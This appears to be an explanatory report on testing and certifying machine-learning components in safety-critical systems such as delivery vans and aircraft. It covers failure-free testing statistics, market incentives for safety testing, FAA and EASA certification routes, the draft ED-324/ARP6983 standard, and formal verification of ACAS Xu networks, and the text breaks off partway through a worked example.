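# Testing and assuring AI in safety-critical systems: common methods and the role of government

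## What AI safety testing must show and why companies supply too little of it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, ventilators, reactor shutdown systems and missile guidance. Engineers have made some of these systems extremely dependable. The fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) estimates that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

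Manufacturers are now adding machine learning to safety-critical systems. This software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Someone has to show that the system is safe enough before it goes into use, and the process varies by industry. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft, usually joins the developer early in the design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, more often gets involved near the end, as the National Academies committee observed. Some industries accept the manufacturer's own checks, while others require checks by an outside body. Governments write rules, buy systems, run some of the tests and fund some of the research.

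The National Academies committee limited its report to machine learning in physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, excluding chatbots. The report was released in October 2025 but reflects knowledge as of the end of 2024, so its remarks on what the newest models cannot do are much more dated than its account of the engineering problem.

### The terms, on one example

An obstacle detector for a delivery van, for example, might have a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network that marks every person, vehicle or object in the road and sends their positions to the braking software. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers that are set during training.

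Testing means running the detector, or the van with the detector in it, on chosen inputs and recording what happens. The detector might get 19,700 out of 20,000 labelled photographs right. Evaluation means judging what such results mean, including whether the 300 misses were distant litter bins or children, and how far the score drops in rain. Verification means checking whether the system meets a stated requirement, such as detecting 99.5 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight. Validation means checking whether the system, and the requirement itself, suit the real use. The detector can pass verification and still fail validation, because a van at motorway speed needs much more than 50 metres to stop.

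Engineers call these four activities TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). They produce evidence about whether a system works and is safe. Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. The National Academies committee once described verification as "validating that the system meets specified requirements", though elsewhere it made the usual distinction between verification and validation.

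Assurance is the justified confidence that a system is safe enough, and also the work that produces it. Developers often present that work as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For the van, the top claim might be that it will not hit people on town deliveries. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support it by covering the detector, what the brakes do when the detector's output is uncertain, and how the van detects a dirty lens. The stated conditions are the operational design domain, the circumstances the makers designed the system for, such as dry roads, daylight and speeds under 30 miles an hour. Road-vehicle engineers usually describe this domain through scenarios. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical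 Products* (Pai and Escorihuela, 2023) proposes describing it through the parameters of the data instead.

A conformity assessment is a formal check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets set requirements. Those requirements often come from a consensus standard, a technical document that a standards body has agreed on. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing body is competent and independent. Such a body may keep sequestered test data, which it withholds from developers so that nobody can train a model on it. In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting safety evidence once the van is on the road.

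### Written requirements and learned behaviour

In the traditional approach to assurance, engineers first list the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and write requirements that bring the risk down to a tolerable level. They divide the requirements among subsystems and then among software modules, and programmers write code to meet them. Tests then check each module against its own requirements, the assembled subsystems against theirs, and finally the whole system against its intended use. This process is called the V-model because diagrams show the design steps descending and the testing steps ascending. Engineers also trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. This lets a reviewer find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

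DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists 71 assurance objectives for Level A, the most critical class, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They also pointed out something odd about this work. Nobody expects it to turn up faults during system assurance, and if it did, that would cast serious doubt on the way the developer had built the software. On their theory, meeting the objectives justifies a belief that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. A little probability shows how much such a belief is worth. Let f be the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults, and q its chance of failing on each use if it is not. The probability of surviving n uses is then

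f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the software is fault-free can be at least 99 per cent sure of a failure-free service life, however long. Littlewood and Strigini proposed an experiment to check the theory but had no results yet, so the theory explains why the traditional method could work but does not prove that it does.

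Nobody can take this route with a learned component, because a classifier's own test score shows that it is not fault-free. The best image classifier that the National Academies committee cited gets 97.0 per cent of cases right on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The committee compared this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10^−9, or one in a billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts single photographs and the second is normally a rate per hour of operation for a whole function. A van that misreads one video frame gets another a fraction of a second later, so one error need not make the function fail. But the difference in units does not explain a gap of seven orders of magnitude, and the committee judged that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close it.

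Using redundant detectors doesn't remove the need for testing, because the detectors may fail together. If six detectors each miss 3 per cent of obstacles and fail independently, they would all miss the same obstacle less than once in a billion times, since 0.03^6 is about 7 × 10^−10. But fog blinds six cameras at once, and networks trained on similar images are likely to share blind spots. NASA's Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to conventional programs in the early 1990s, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Even if several teams each write their own version of a program, no feasible experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, help more than extra cameras because they depend on different physics, but how much more still has to be measured.

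Apart from its error rate, a learned component is hard to assure because it lacks the written functional specification that each component has in a traditional design. The National Academies committee described the set of training examples as the specification. Engineers cannot write down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so that requirement is only implicit in the labelled images. A model can also learn irrelevant features of those images. One classifier for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. No line of its code refers to snow, so tracing cannot expose the mistake. Tests that exercise every line of code, which are standard for aviation software, cannot expose it either, because a neural network runs the same few lines of arithmetic on every image.

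Unfamiliar inputs are another problem. The committee calls streets an open world, because new kinds of vehicle and object keep appearing even within the operational design domain. The van therefore needs a way to detect that it does not recognise an object. Novelty detectors compare the new object with known ones, but a network learns only the features it needed to separate the classes in its training data. If a new object differs in some way that never varied during training, the network represents it as something familiar. Engineers can estimate the error rate by holding back a few known kinds of object and presenting them as if they were new. The estimate is good only if those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones the van will meet, which the committee said nobody can check before deployment. The same weakness affects how the van detects the domain's boundary, because a van that must stop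 in fog may have to recognise the fog with a camera that the fog impairs.

New objects also require retraining, and the National Academies committee considers a loop of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining essential for any system in an open world. The committee noted that most safety standards already require manufacturers to control versions and re-test after changes. With ordinary code, an engineer can often argue that a change to one module does not affect the others, but retraining may change every number in the network. Small changes to training data or configuration can have very large effects on behaviour, so it is hard to say which of the old test results still hold.

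Whether a detection error does harm depends on the rest of the vehicle and the people using it. Radar may catch an obstacle that the detector misses, and late braking can cause a crash even when the detector works perfectly. A passenger can block a sensor, and a supervising driver can lose track of what the vehicle is doing. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine-learning systems, advises treating every model as an unreliable component and asking how the whole system can still be safe. Machine-learning researchers mostly measure the model by itself. The National Academies committee found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice about evaluating the integrated system once it is in use.

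The National Academies committee proposed rebuilding the V-model around data. Developers would divide the operational design domain into a catalogue of scenarios, set an accuracy target for each based on the harm at stake, and collect enough examples to reach it, so that good results in easy traffic could not hide bad ones at a dark crossing. A separate team would gather the verification data to its own specification. Each component would also have to give accurate probabilities for its outputs. Those it rates at 0.99 must be right 99 times in 100, so that a vehicle can slow down when the probability falls. The committee presented this approach as promising, but concluded in the same chapter that current components fall short of safety-critical standards.

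### How many trials without a failure

When tracing and proof no longer work, assurance has to rely more on testing. It is easy to say how much testing is enough in the best case, where the tests produce no failures.

Let p be the failure rate that the tester wants to rule out, as a probability per trial. A system that fails at exactly that rate passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses n large enough to push this chance down to 5 per cent:

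(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step uses two approximations. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So about 3/p trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below p. This confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that this particular system has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

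*Driving to Safety*, a study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The table uses the study's rates of reported crashes and injuries for American drivers in 2013, a rounded rate for deaths, and the one-in-a-billion target from aviation. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

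| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free exposure needed | Time for a fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 190 crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 4 weeks |
| 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 9 weeks |
| 1 death per 100 million miles | 300 million miles | 14 years |
| 1 failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

Kalra and Paddock used the exact death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles and 12.5 years. A developer can therefore demonstrate a crash or injury rate, but not a death rate, by driving the cars before putting them on sale. These figures are lower bounds because they assume no failures, and real fleets have some. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, which would take the same 100 cars some 400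 years. Accepting a lower level of confidence helps only a little. At 50 per cent, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the multiplier falls from 3 to 0.7, and at 99 per cent it rises to 4.6.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, that the failure rate stays constant from trial to trial, that the trials match the conditions of real use in the same proportions, and that every failure is noticed. Three hundred million miles around one sunny suburb would meet the mileage requirement but provide little evidence about driving in Boston snow. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how a faulty procedure for generating tests may never produce the inputs on which the system fails. Further passes would then seem reassuring but give the assessor no information, and only evidence from outside the tests can rule this out.

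The system must also stay the same, a condition that is hardest to meet for a learned component that needs regular retraining. After an update, p is unknown again, and strictly the count returns to zero. Suppose the RAND fleet of 100 cars gets new software every month. It covers about 1.8 million miles between updates, and by the 3/p rule a month without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

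Fixing bugs as they appear does not make the required amount of testing practical either. Butler and Finelli examined records of an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 as its developers removed six bugs. They extrapolated the trend to the reliability that a flight-control system needs. If that trend held, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take an expected 340,000 years of testing.

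The natural response to a failed test run, fixing the fault and starting again from zero, is less cautious than it sounds because it discards the failure, which is evidence about the software's quality. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing.

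Many specialists think the bare mileage count is also too pessimistic because it leaves out everything else engineers know about a vehicle. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, one contributor objected that nobody develops a vehicle without abundant precautions, so assessors should ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already support. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated this with Bayesian statistics, which combines prior belief with new evidence, using the least favourable prior that the assessor's knowledge allows. They found that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims, although some targets remain too high to verify in practice. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, used similar reasoning to apply part of an old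 version's record to a replacement that its makers believe to be better. A developer can therefore keep some of the earlier evidence after an update, but has to justify whatever it keeps.

The other option is to stage rare events rather than wait for them. In scenario-based testing, the tester runs the van, in simulation or on a track, through a thousand versions of a child stepping out from behind a parked car, which is far quicker than driving until it happens. But to turn the results into a failure rate, the tester must also know how often each scenario occurs on real roads and whether the test set omits any dangerous ones. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argued that the method, already common for autonomous vehicles, needs a firmer statistical basis.

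### Why firms test too little

Evidence of this quality is expensive, and the firm that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Economists call it a market failure when private incentives lead to less of something than would be best for society. Four market failures affect safety testing.

Buyers cannot see how safe a system is, and this problem is worse than for most goods because, by the 3/p rule, even long experience with a product reveals little about rare failures. For example, a haulage company might drive 10 million miles a year and have a choice of two driving systems, one that causes a death every 100 million miles and one that is five times as dangerous. Its chance of a year without a death is about 90 per cent with the safer system and about 61 per cent with the other. Most buyers of the more dangerous system will therefore see no deaths in a year and have no reason to pay extra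 for the safer one, so its maker cannot recover the cost of making it safer. As the National Academies committee described, products then reach the market on a presumption of trust that lasts until they demonstrably fail. A certificate from an outside tester could give buyers the information they lack, provided they can believe it. But a tester paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, as experiments with auditors in other industries have confirmed.

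Some of the harm from AI failures falls on people who neither bought nor sold the system. A pedestrian has no say in which detector a van uses, and neither the van's maker nor its owner will take full account of her injuries unless something forces them to. So even a perfectly informed buyer would want less testing than is best for society as a whole.

Much of the most useful testing work, such as building a catalogue of dangerous scenarios, a reliable simulator or a method for measuring novelty detection, also benefits rivals who did not pay for it. The National Academies committee found that only a few public data sets exist for safety-critical machine learning, and that they cover very few applications. Ordinary machine learning, by contrast, owes much of its progress to shared data sets such as ImageNet.

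In a hypothetical example, a shared test facility with a track, simulators and a store of images withheld from developers costs $10 million. Ten firms would each gain $2 million from it through cheaper development and fewer recalls, and the public would gain $15 million through fewer accidents. The gains total $35 million, so building it would leave society $25 million better off. But a firm that built it alone would lose $8 million, so none would. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $1 million and gain $2 million. Each would do better still, however, by using the facility while the other nine paid for it. If fewer than five firms paid, each of those would lose money.

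An industry club can solve this if it can exclude firms that don't pay. That works for a test track but poorly for a published method, which anyone can copy. A club also counts only its members' gains. If the facility cost $25 million, the firms would not build it even if they cooperated perfectly, because their combined gain is only $20 million, although society as a whole would still come out $10 million ahead. In the original case, a government could levy $1 million from each firm and build the facility at no cost to the taxpayer, or give one firm a little over $8 million to build it. In the $25 million case, it would have to contribute at least $5 million on the public's behalf.

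The last failure is that firms have little reason to be the first to adopt a common testing method. A firm that adopts one alone must change its procedures and retrain its staff, yet customers cannot compare its results with any other firm's. If its rivals publish only flattering figures, it may even lose sales by being candid. Once most firms have adopted the method, joining them can become worthwhile, because customers expect the results and one set of tests may be accepted in several countries. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that standardised evaluations could make it cheaper to operate across borders and easier for new firms to enter the market. A deadline set by a large purchaser or a regulator may be enough to make all firms switch. This would need little public money, so this failure is cheaper to fix than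 the shortage of shared facilities.

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) made a similar case for AI research in general. He argued that firms will underinvest in costly work that has no immediate commercial return, and may fail to coordinate where there is no clear demand. He did not estimate the size of the shortfall, which is harder to establish than its existence.

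Liability, reputation and insurance do give companies reasons to test. Liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, a damaged reputation loses it customers, and insurance turns a future risk into a premium due now. Kraprayoon himself counted autonomous vehicle crashes among the failures that companies will fix unprompted, because they are visible and expensive. The table above suggests he is right about crashes and injuries, because a fleet reveals their rates within weeks or months. Insurers can then price them, courts can deal with them case by case, and customers can read about them. Where failures are frequent, visible and easy to trace to a product, and the maker can afford to pay for them, these pressures may well be enough, and a compulsory test would mainly add cost.

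Liability and insurance give companies less reason to test when accidents are very rare, fault is hard to prove, or the firm can't pay for the harm it causes. An insurer has no claims history for an accident that should happen once in a billion hours, although it can still create demand for testing by refusing cover until it sees test results. Victims may be unable to show which of several interacting components was at fault. A firm may also have too few assets to cover the damage. Suppose a start-up with assets of $50 million runs a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $5 million, but the firm's own expected loss is only $0.5 million because it can lose no more than its assets. It would therefore lose money by paying $2 million for a test that removed the risk, even though the test would benefit society. Requiring the firm to insure against the full $500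 million would make the test worth buying, if any insurer knew enough to quote a price.

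## Aircraft: approving a neural network for the cockpit

Aviation relies less on liability and insurance than most industries, because nobody may fit safety-related equipment to an airliner until a government authority has approved the design. The FAA does this in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Both agencies built their software rules around written requirements, which left software trained on data without a route to approval. A means of compliance is a method that the authority accepts for showing that a product meets a rule. As late as March 2022, there was no recognised means of compliance for machine learning, even in systems of low criticality, according to *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II* (Schumann, 2022). *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft still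 contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

### A network that suggests an altitude

Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. A conventional algorithm can calculate that altitude, but it needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives the fullest account. Cofer works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the company seeking approval, and it gives no figures for the network's accuracy.

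Collins and the FAA picked the function because little can go wrong with it. Aviation engineers give each piece of software a design assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have, and the level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. The table shows how many objectives DO-178C, the airborne software standard, sets at each level and how thoroughly tests must exercise the code.

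| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries or deaths possible | 69 | Every branch |
| C | Major, with a much heavier crew workload | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

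Recommended Cruise Level is at level D. A poor suggestion wastes fuel, but the pilot can ignore it, and air traffic control normally has to clear any change of altitude. This let both sides work out what evidence a neural network needs for approval without putting flights at much risk.

It also let them avoid two of the hardest problems. DO-178C does not require level D developers to trace source code to detailed requirements or to measure structural coverage, shown in the table's last column. In a conventional program, structural coverage is useful for finding untested code. If a cruise-altitude program has a branch for flight with one engine out and no test enters it, the coverage report shows the gap. The engineers must then find out whether they forgot a test, forgot a requirement or wrote unnecessary code.

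A neural network always gets a clean coverage report, because every input runs through the same few lines of arithmetic. The only branch in a typical layer replaces negative totals with zero, and a single input usually exercises both sides, since some neurons' totals are negative and others positive. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore give 100 per cent coverage. Coverage would still be 100 per cent if someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, because it measures only which code runs, and the network's behaviour depends on the weights.

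Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. Collins also explained where the training data came from, how it had prepared them, and which tools and settings it had used in training, and included test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The FAA uses issue papers to settle questions that its rules and guidance do not answer. This one applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The FAA did not treat the network's being only one part of a larger piece of software as a reason to relax the assurance requirements.

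The agreement shows that a neural network can pass through the existing process, but this case was also easy because a conventional algorithm already computes cruise altitudes. A tester can therefore check the network's answer to any input against the algorithm's. No such reference exists for a camera that looks for runways, and most of the cockpit uses in Waller's EASA overview, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, are of that kind: spotting other aircraft, guiding a landing and detecting an obstructed runway.

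The low rating also depends on the assumption that the pilot will notice bad advice. EASA warns that people may trust such a system too much or too little, and it told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in a September paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" (EASA, 2026). The assumption is safe enough for altitude advice but less safe for a system that pilots must overrule within seconds, as the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed for conventional software.

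### Learning assurance

By 2021, EASA was arguing that assurance should focus on the data and the learning process, and that the main difficulty was guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform well on data it had never seen (Aviation Today, 2021). It called its answer "learning assurance", the planned work by which a developer shows, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and copes with new and slightly altered inputs.

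The work follows a W-shaped lifecycle, which adds a second V to the conventional engineering V-model. One V covers the data and training, and the other covers building the trained network into the aircraft. The example below is Schumann's case study of a network that detects airport runway signs, although the details are illustrative.

The developer first defines a machine-learning constituent, which is the model plus the processing of its inputs and outputs. The constituent has its own requirements, such as the distance from which it must read a sign, and its own operational design domain, meaning conditions such as paved runways, day and night, and no snow on the signs. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on Europe's newest draft guidance, reports that EASA also treats the domain as a substitute for traceability. If engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, they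 can at least show that it occurred within the declared conditions.

The next step is data management, in which the developer writes requirements for complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, then verifies the data against them. If the domain includes night landings in rain, someone has to show that the data include enough examples of wet signs in the dark. The developer splits the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set for the final check. "Validation" here is a machine-learning term for tuning and has little to do with checking that a system suits its real use. The developer also records the exact data and settings behind each model version, so that an investigator can work back from a fault.

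Training takes place on the ground, and the finished model does not change in flight. EASA prefers developers to rely as little as possible on the training software. A developer who claims that the training process reliably produces safe models has to qualify the training tools. Otherwise, the evidence of safety must come from examining the finished model.

That examination includes what EASA calls a quantifiable generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may do in service than in tests. The simplest comes from a textbook result, Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the developer tests the model on n independent cases that played no part in building it. Then with confidence 1 − δ,

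true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 20,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 0.009. A detector that misreads 1 per cent of the test signs could therefore misread up to about 1.9 per cent in service. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million images. The bound holds only if the test images come from the same mix of conditions as real flights, so it depends on the data management before it. EASA also expects tests with noise, small disturbances and abnormal conditions. It funded a research project, MLEAP, to find out which methods work in practice for all of this.

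In the last stage of the W, developers check that the installed model still behaves like the trained one. They train the model on powerful computers, in languages that may be unsuitable for avionics, then convert it to run on a small certified processor, which might store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. This rounding can change the model's decision when the options score closely. The developer must document every conversion and show that it does no harm, for example by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The joint international draft standard requires this comparison at the level of the integrated system or software, because conventional checks on individual software and hardware items cannot show whether the model as a whole has changed. Any later change to the processor or development tools requires a new analysis of which evidence is still valid.

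EASA also asks for explanations and recordings. Engineers and investigators need enough technical detail to trace a fault, while a pilot needs a short explanation in time to act on it. The recordings support in-service monitoring and accident investigation.

EASA still does not accept neural networks in the most critical roles. It has said it will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts are at level C or below, and only models that learned offline from labelled examples. Putting the network inside a larger system does not lower the network's level. This caution is reasonable given the error rates in the previous section. Learning assurance can show that a developer worked carefully and measured the result, but it does not reduce those rates to what the most critical functions need.

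### Two routes to approval

EASA has tried to write the objectives before approving products. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and guidance on AI that assists people in 2021. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, also covers AI that works in a team with people. The guidance is not binding, but applicants can use it until formal rules exist. It classifies AI by how much authority people give it. At Level 1 the system assists a person who makes the decisions, at Level 2 it takes some actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. This scale is separate from the design assurance levels. An altitude adviser and a runway overrun warning system could both be Level 1 even if a failure in one would be more dangerous than a failure in the other.

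The FAA has moved from individual cases towards general rules. It began examining machine learning around 2021, held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, and issued a roadmap in 2024. Applicants work within the existing rules and agree on something new only where those rules clearly fall short. But *Technical Discipline*, an FAA web page on its machine-learning work, states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA wants to start with less critical functions and lower-risk aircraft, such as drones and cargo planes, and only with models that stop learning before they enter service.

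In practice the two routes overlap. EASA also handles early applications case by case, through special conditions and certification review items, and it tested its guidance on use cases such as a landing aid from the Swiss company Daedalean and automatic taxiing with Boeing. The FAA wants consensus standards eventually. Both routes have drawbacks, though. Guidance written before products exist may require evidence that nobody knows how to produce, and the generalisation bound may be an example. A case-by-case agreement binds only the parties and often contains commercial secrets, so the next company may have to repeat much of the work. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both agencies publish more detailed papers on common uses. This would cost little and would share knowledge that one applicant has already paid to develop.

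The FAA's approach produced an agreed method for a real function. In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun alerting to come first, followed by traffic detection. EASA's overview for the Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026 lists guidance, a draft rule and research, but no approved product.

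A manufacturer that sells worldwide needs both agencies to accept its evidence. They do so for conventional software because both recognise DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee. Machine learning has no equivalent, so a company may have to certify the same network twice, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost would keep the technology out of aircraft. They work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins and so have an interest in making this argument, but paying twice to certify a low-criticality function would be hard to justify.

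### What the FAA wants to see in the finished model

The candidate for a shared standard goes by two numbers, ED-324 at the European body EUROCAE and ARP6983 at its American counterpart, SAE International. A joint committee of companies, authorities and universities has worked on it since 2019. It follows the W-shaped lifecycle and uses EASA's idea of learning assurance. The FAA has complained that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and says too little about evaluating the finished one. In its meetings with industry it has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then evidence in the deployed system:

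- **Precision:** how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its operational design domain, which is the intended behaviour, and what it does outside, which is the unintended behaviour.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions in use.
- **Level of confidence:** a quantitative assessment of how good a calculated output is.
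- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the modelling data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

For example, if adding 100 kilograms of fuel changes an altitude adviser's recommendation by 4,000 feet, the model fails on sensitivity, even if its makers documented the training carefully.

The complaint has some merit, because a learned model usually has a known error rate. A careful process therefore cannot justify believing that the model is free of faults, as it might for conventional code, and what matters most is the size and pattern of the errors. But the FAA's list also depends on process. A test score means little if the test images leaked into the training set or if nobody checked the labels. Data completeness, the last item on the list, is largely a matter of data management.

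The committee answered part of the criticism when it briefed the FAA in August 2025. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the draft as performance-based, with requirements for performance and data quality set at system level. They also describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That description is awkward for a model whose outputs are right only most of the time, unless "correct" means that the error rate stays below an agreed threshold. The FAA's six characteristics would help define that threshold, so the two approaches look easier to combine than the dispute suggests.

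EASA has different concerns about the draft. It mainly wants the standard to be ready in time for its own rules. It also wants the text to keep covering air traffic control as well as aircraft, and to reflect a wide range of industrial experience.

### Where the standard and the rules stand

ED-324/ARP6983 is still a draft. A first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's official page, now lists a target of 31 December 2026 and another meeting on 7 December. A companion report of worked use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

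The first issue will cover only levels C and D, and only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. It plans a second issue on further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors, for which separate reports are in preparation. The omission of human factors matters because the case for a low criticality rating often depends on a pilot catching mistakes.

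The agencies will align only if they both recognise the document once it is published, the FAA through an advisory circular and EASA through its acceptable means of compliance. That would solve the problem of who adopts a common method first, because every applicant would know that both agencies accept the same evidence.

EASA's formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft detailed specifications and guidance for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and the public had three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that this proposal was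 generic and that a second would add its requirements to the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

That second proposal is late. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) scheduled it for the first quarter of 2026, with final decisions on both proposals in 2027. EASA's public list of drafts, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, did not include it at the end of May, and EASA's September overview did not mention it. The same month, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular domains. A further proposal, for fields such as aerodromes, was due at the end of 2026 and would not lead to final rules before 2028.

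The guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3, which includes operations in which the human user is absent. It also extends the technical scope to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit statements of knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that large language models are also in scope, under strict limits on criticality.

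The draft's most contentious idea may be "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based only on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for the accidents it prevents. EASA now proposes that a system that demonstrably makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a set floor. The idea makes sense for something like a runway-overrun warning on an aircraft that would otherwise have none. But an applicant would need to measure the benefit before the system had much of a record. The draft suggests shadow operations, in which a system runs on real flights without influencing them. These would provide some of the evidence by showing how often the system gives correct warnings, but they would not show how pilots respond to them.

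### What a proof can establish

Tests check only a sample of a network's possible inputs, and a statistical bound such as Hoeffding's limits only its average error. For some small networks, engineers can prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. The best-known example comes from collision avoidance.

Airliners already carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA sponsored a family of successors called ACAS X. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as sequences of uncertain events, assigned penalties to collisions and needless alarms, and had a computer find the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each combination of positions and speeds. The equipment looks up this advice in a very large table during flight. EU rules have allowed airliners to use ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, since Regulation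 2025/520 of March 2025, according to EASA's safety plan. ACAS Xa contains no neural network, but checking its computer-generated advice took unusual mathematics. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin and colleagues (2017) proved when a given piece of advice is safe under stated assumptions about how aircraft move. They then compared the theorem with a development version of the table and found cases where the two disagreed.

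Researchers introduced neural networks in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. An early table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for typical certified avionics, so they trained 45 small networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options, from no alert to a hard turn. The system selects the option with the lowest score.

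Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove things about these networks. Their method uses the fact that a neuron of this type computes max(0, z), and so has two modes. It outputs zero if its total z is negative, and passes z on otherwise. In either mode it is a straight-line function. Take a toy network whose score for an input x between 0 and 5 is

s = 2 × max(0, x) − max(0, x − 3)

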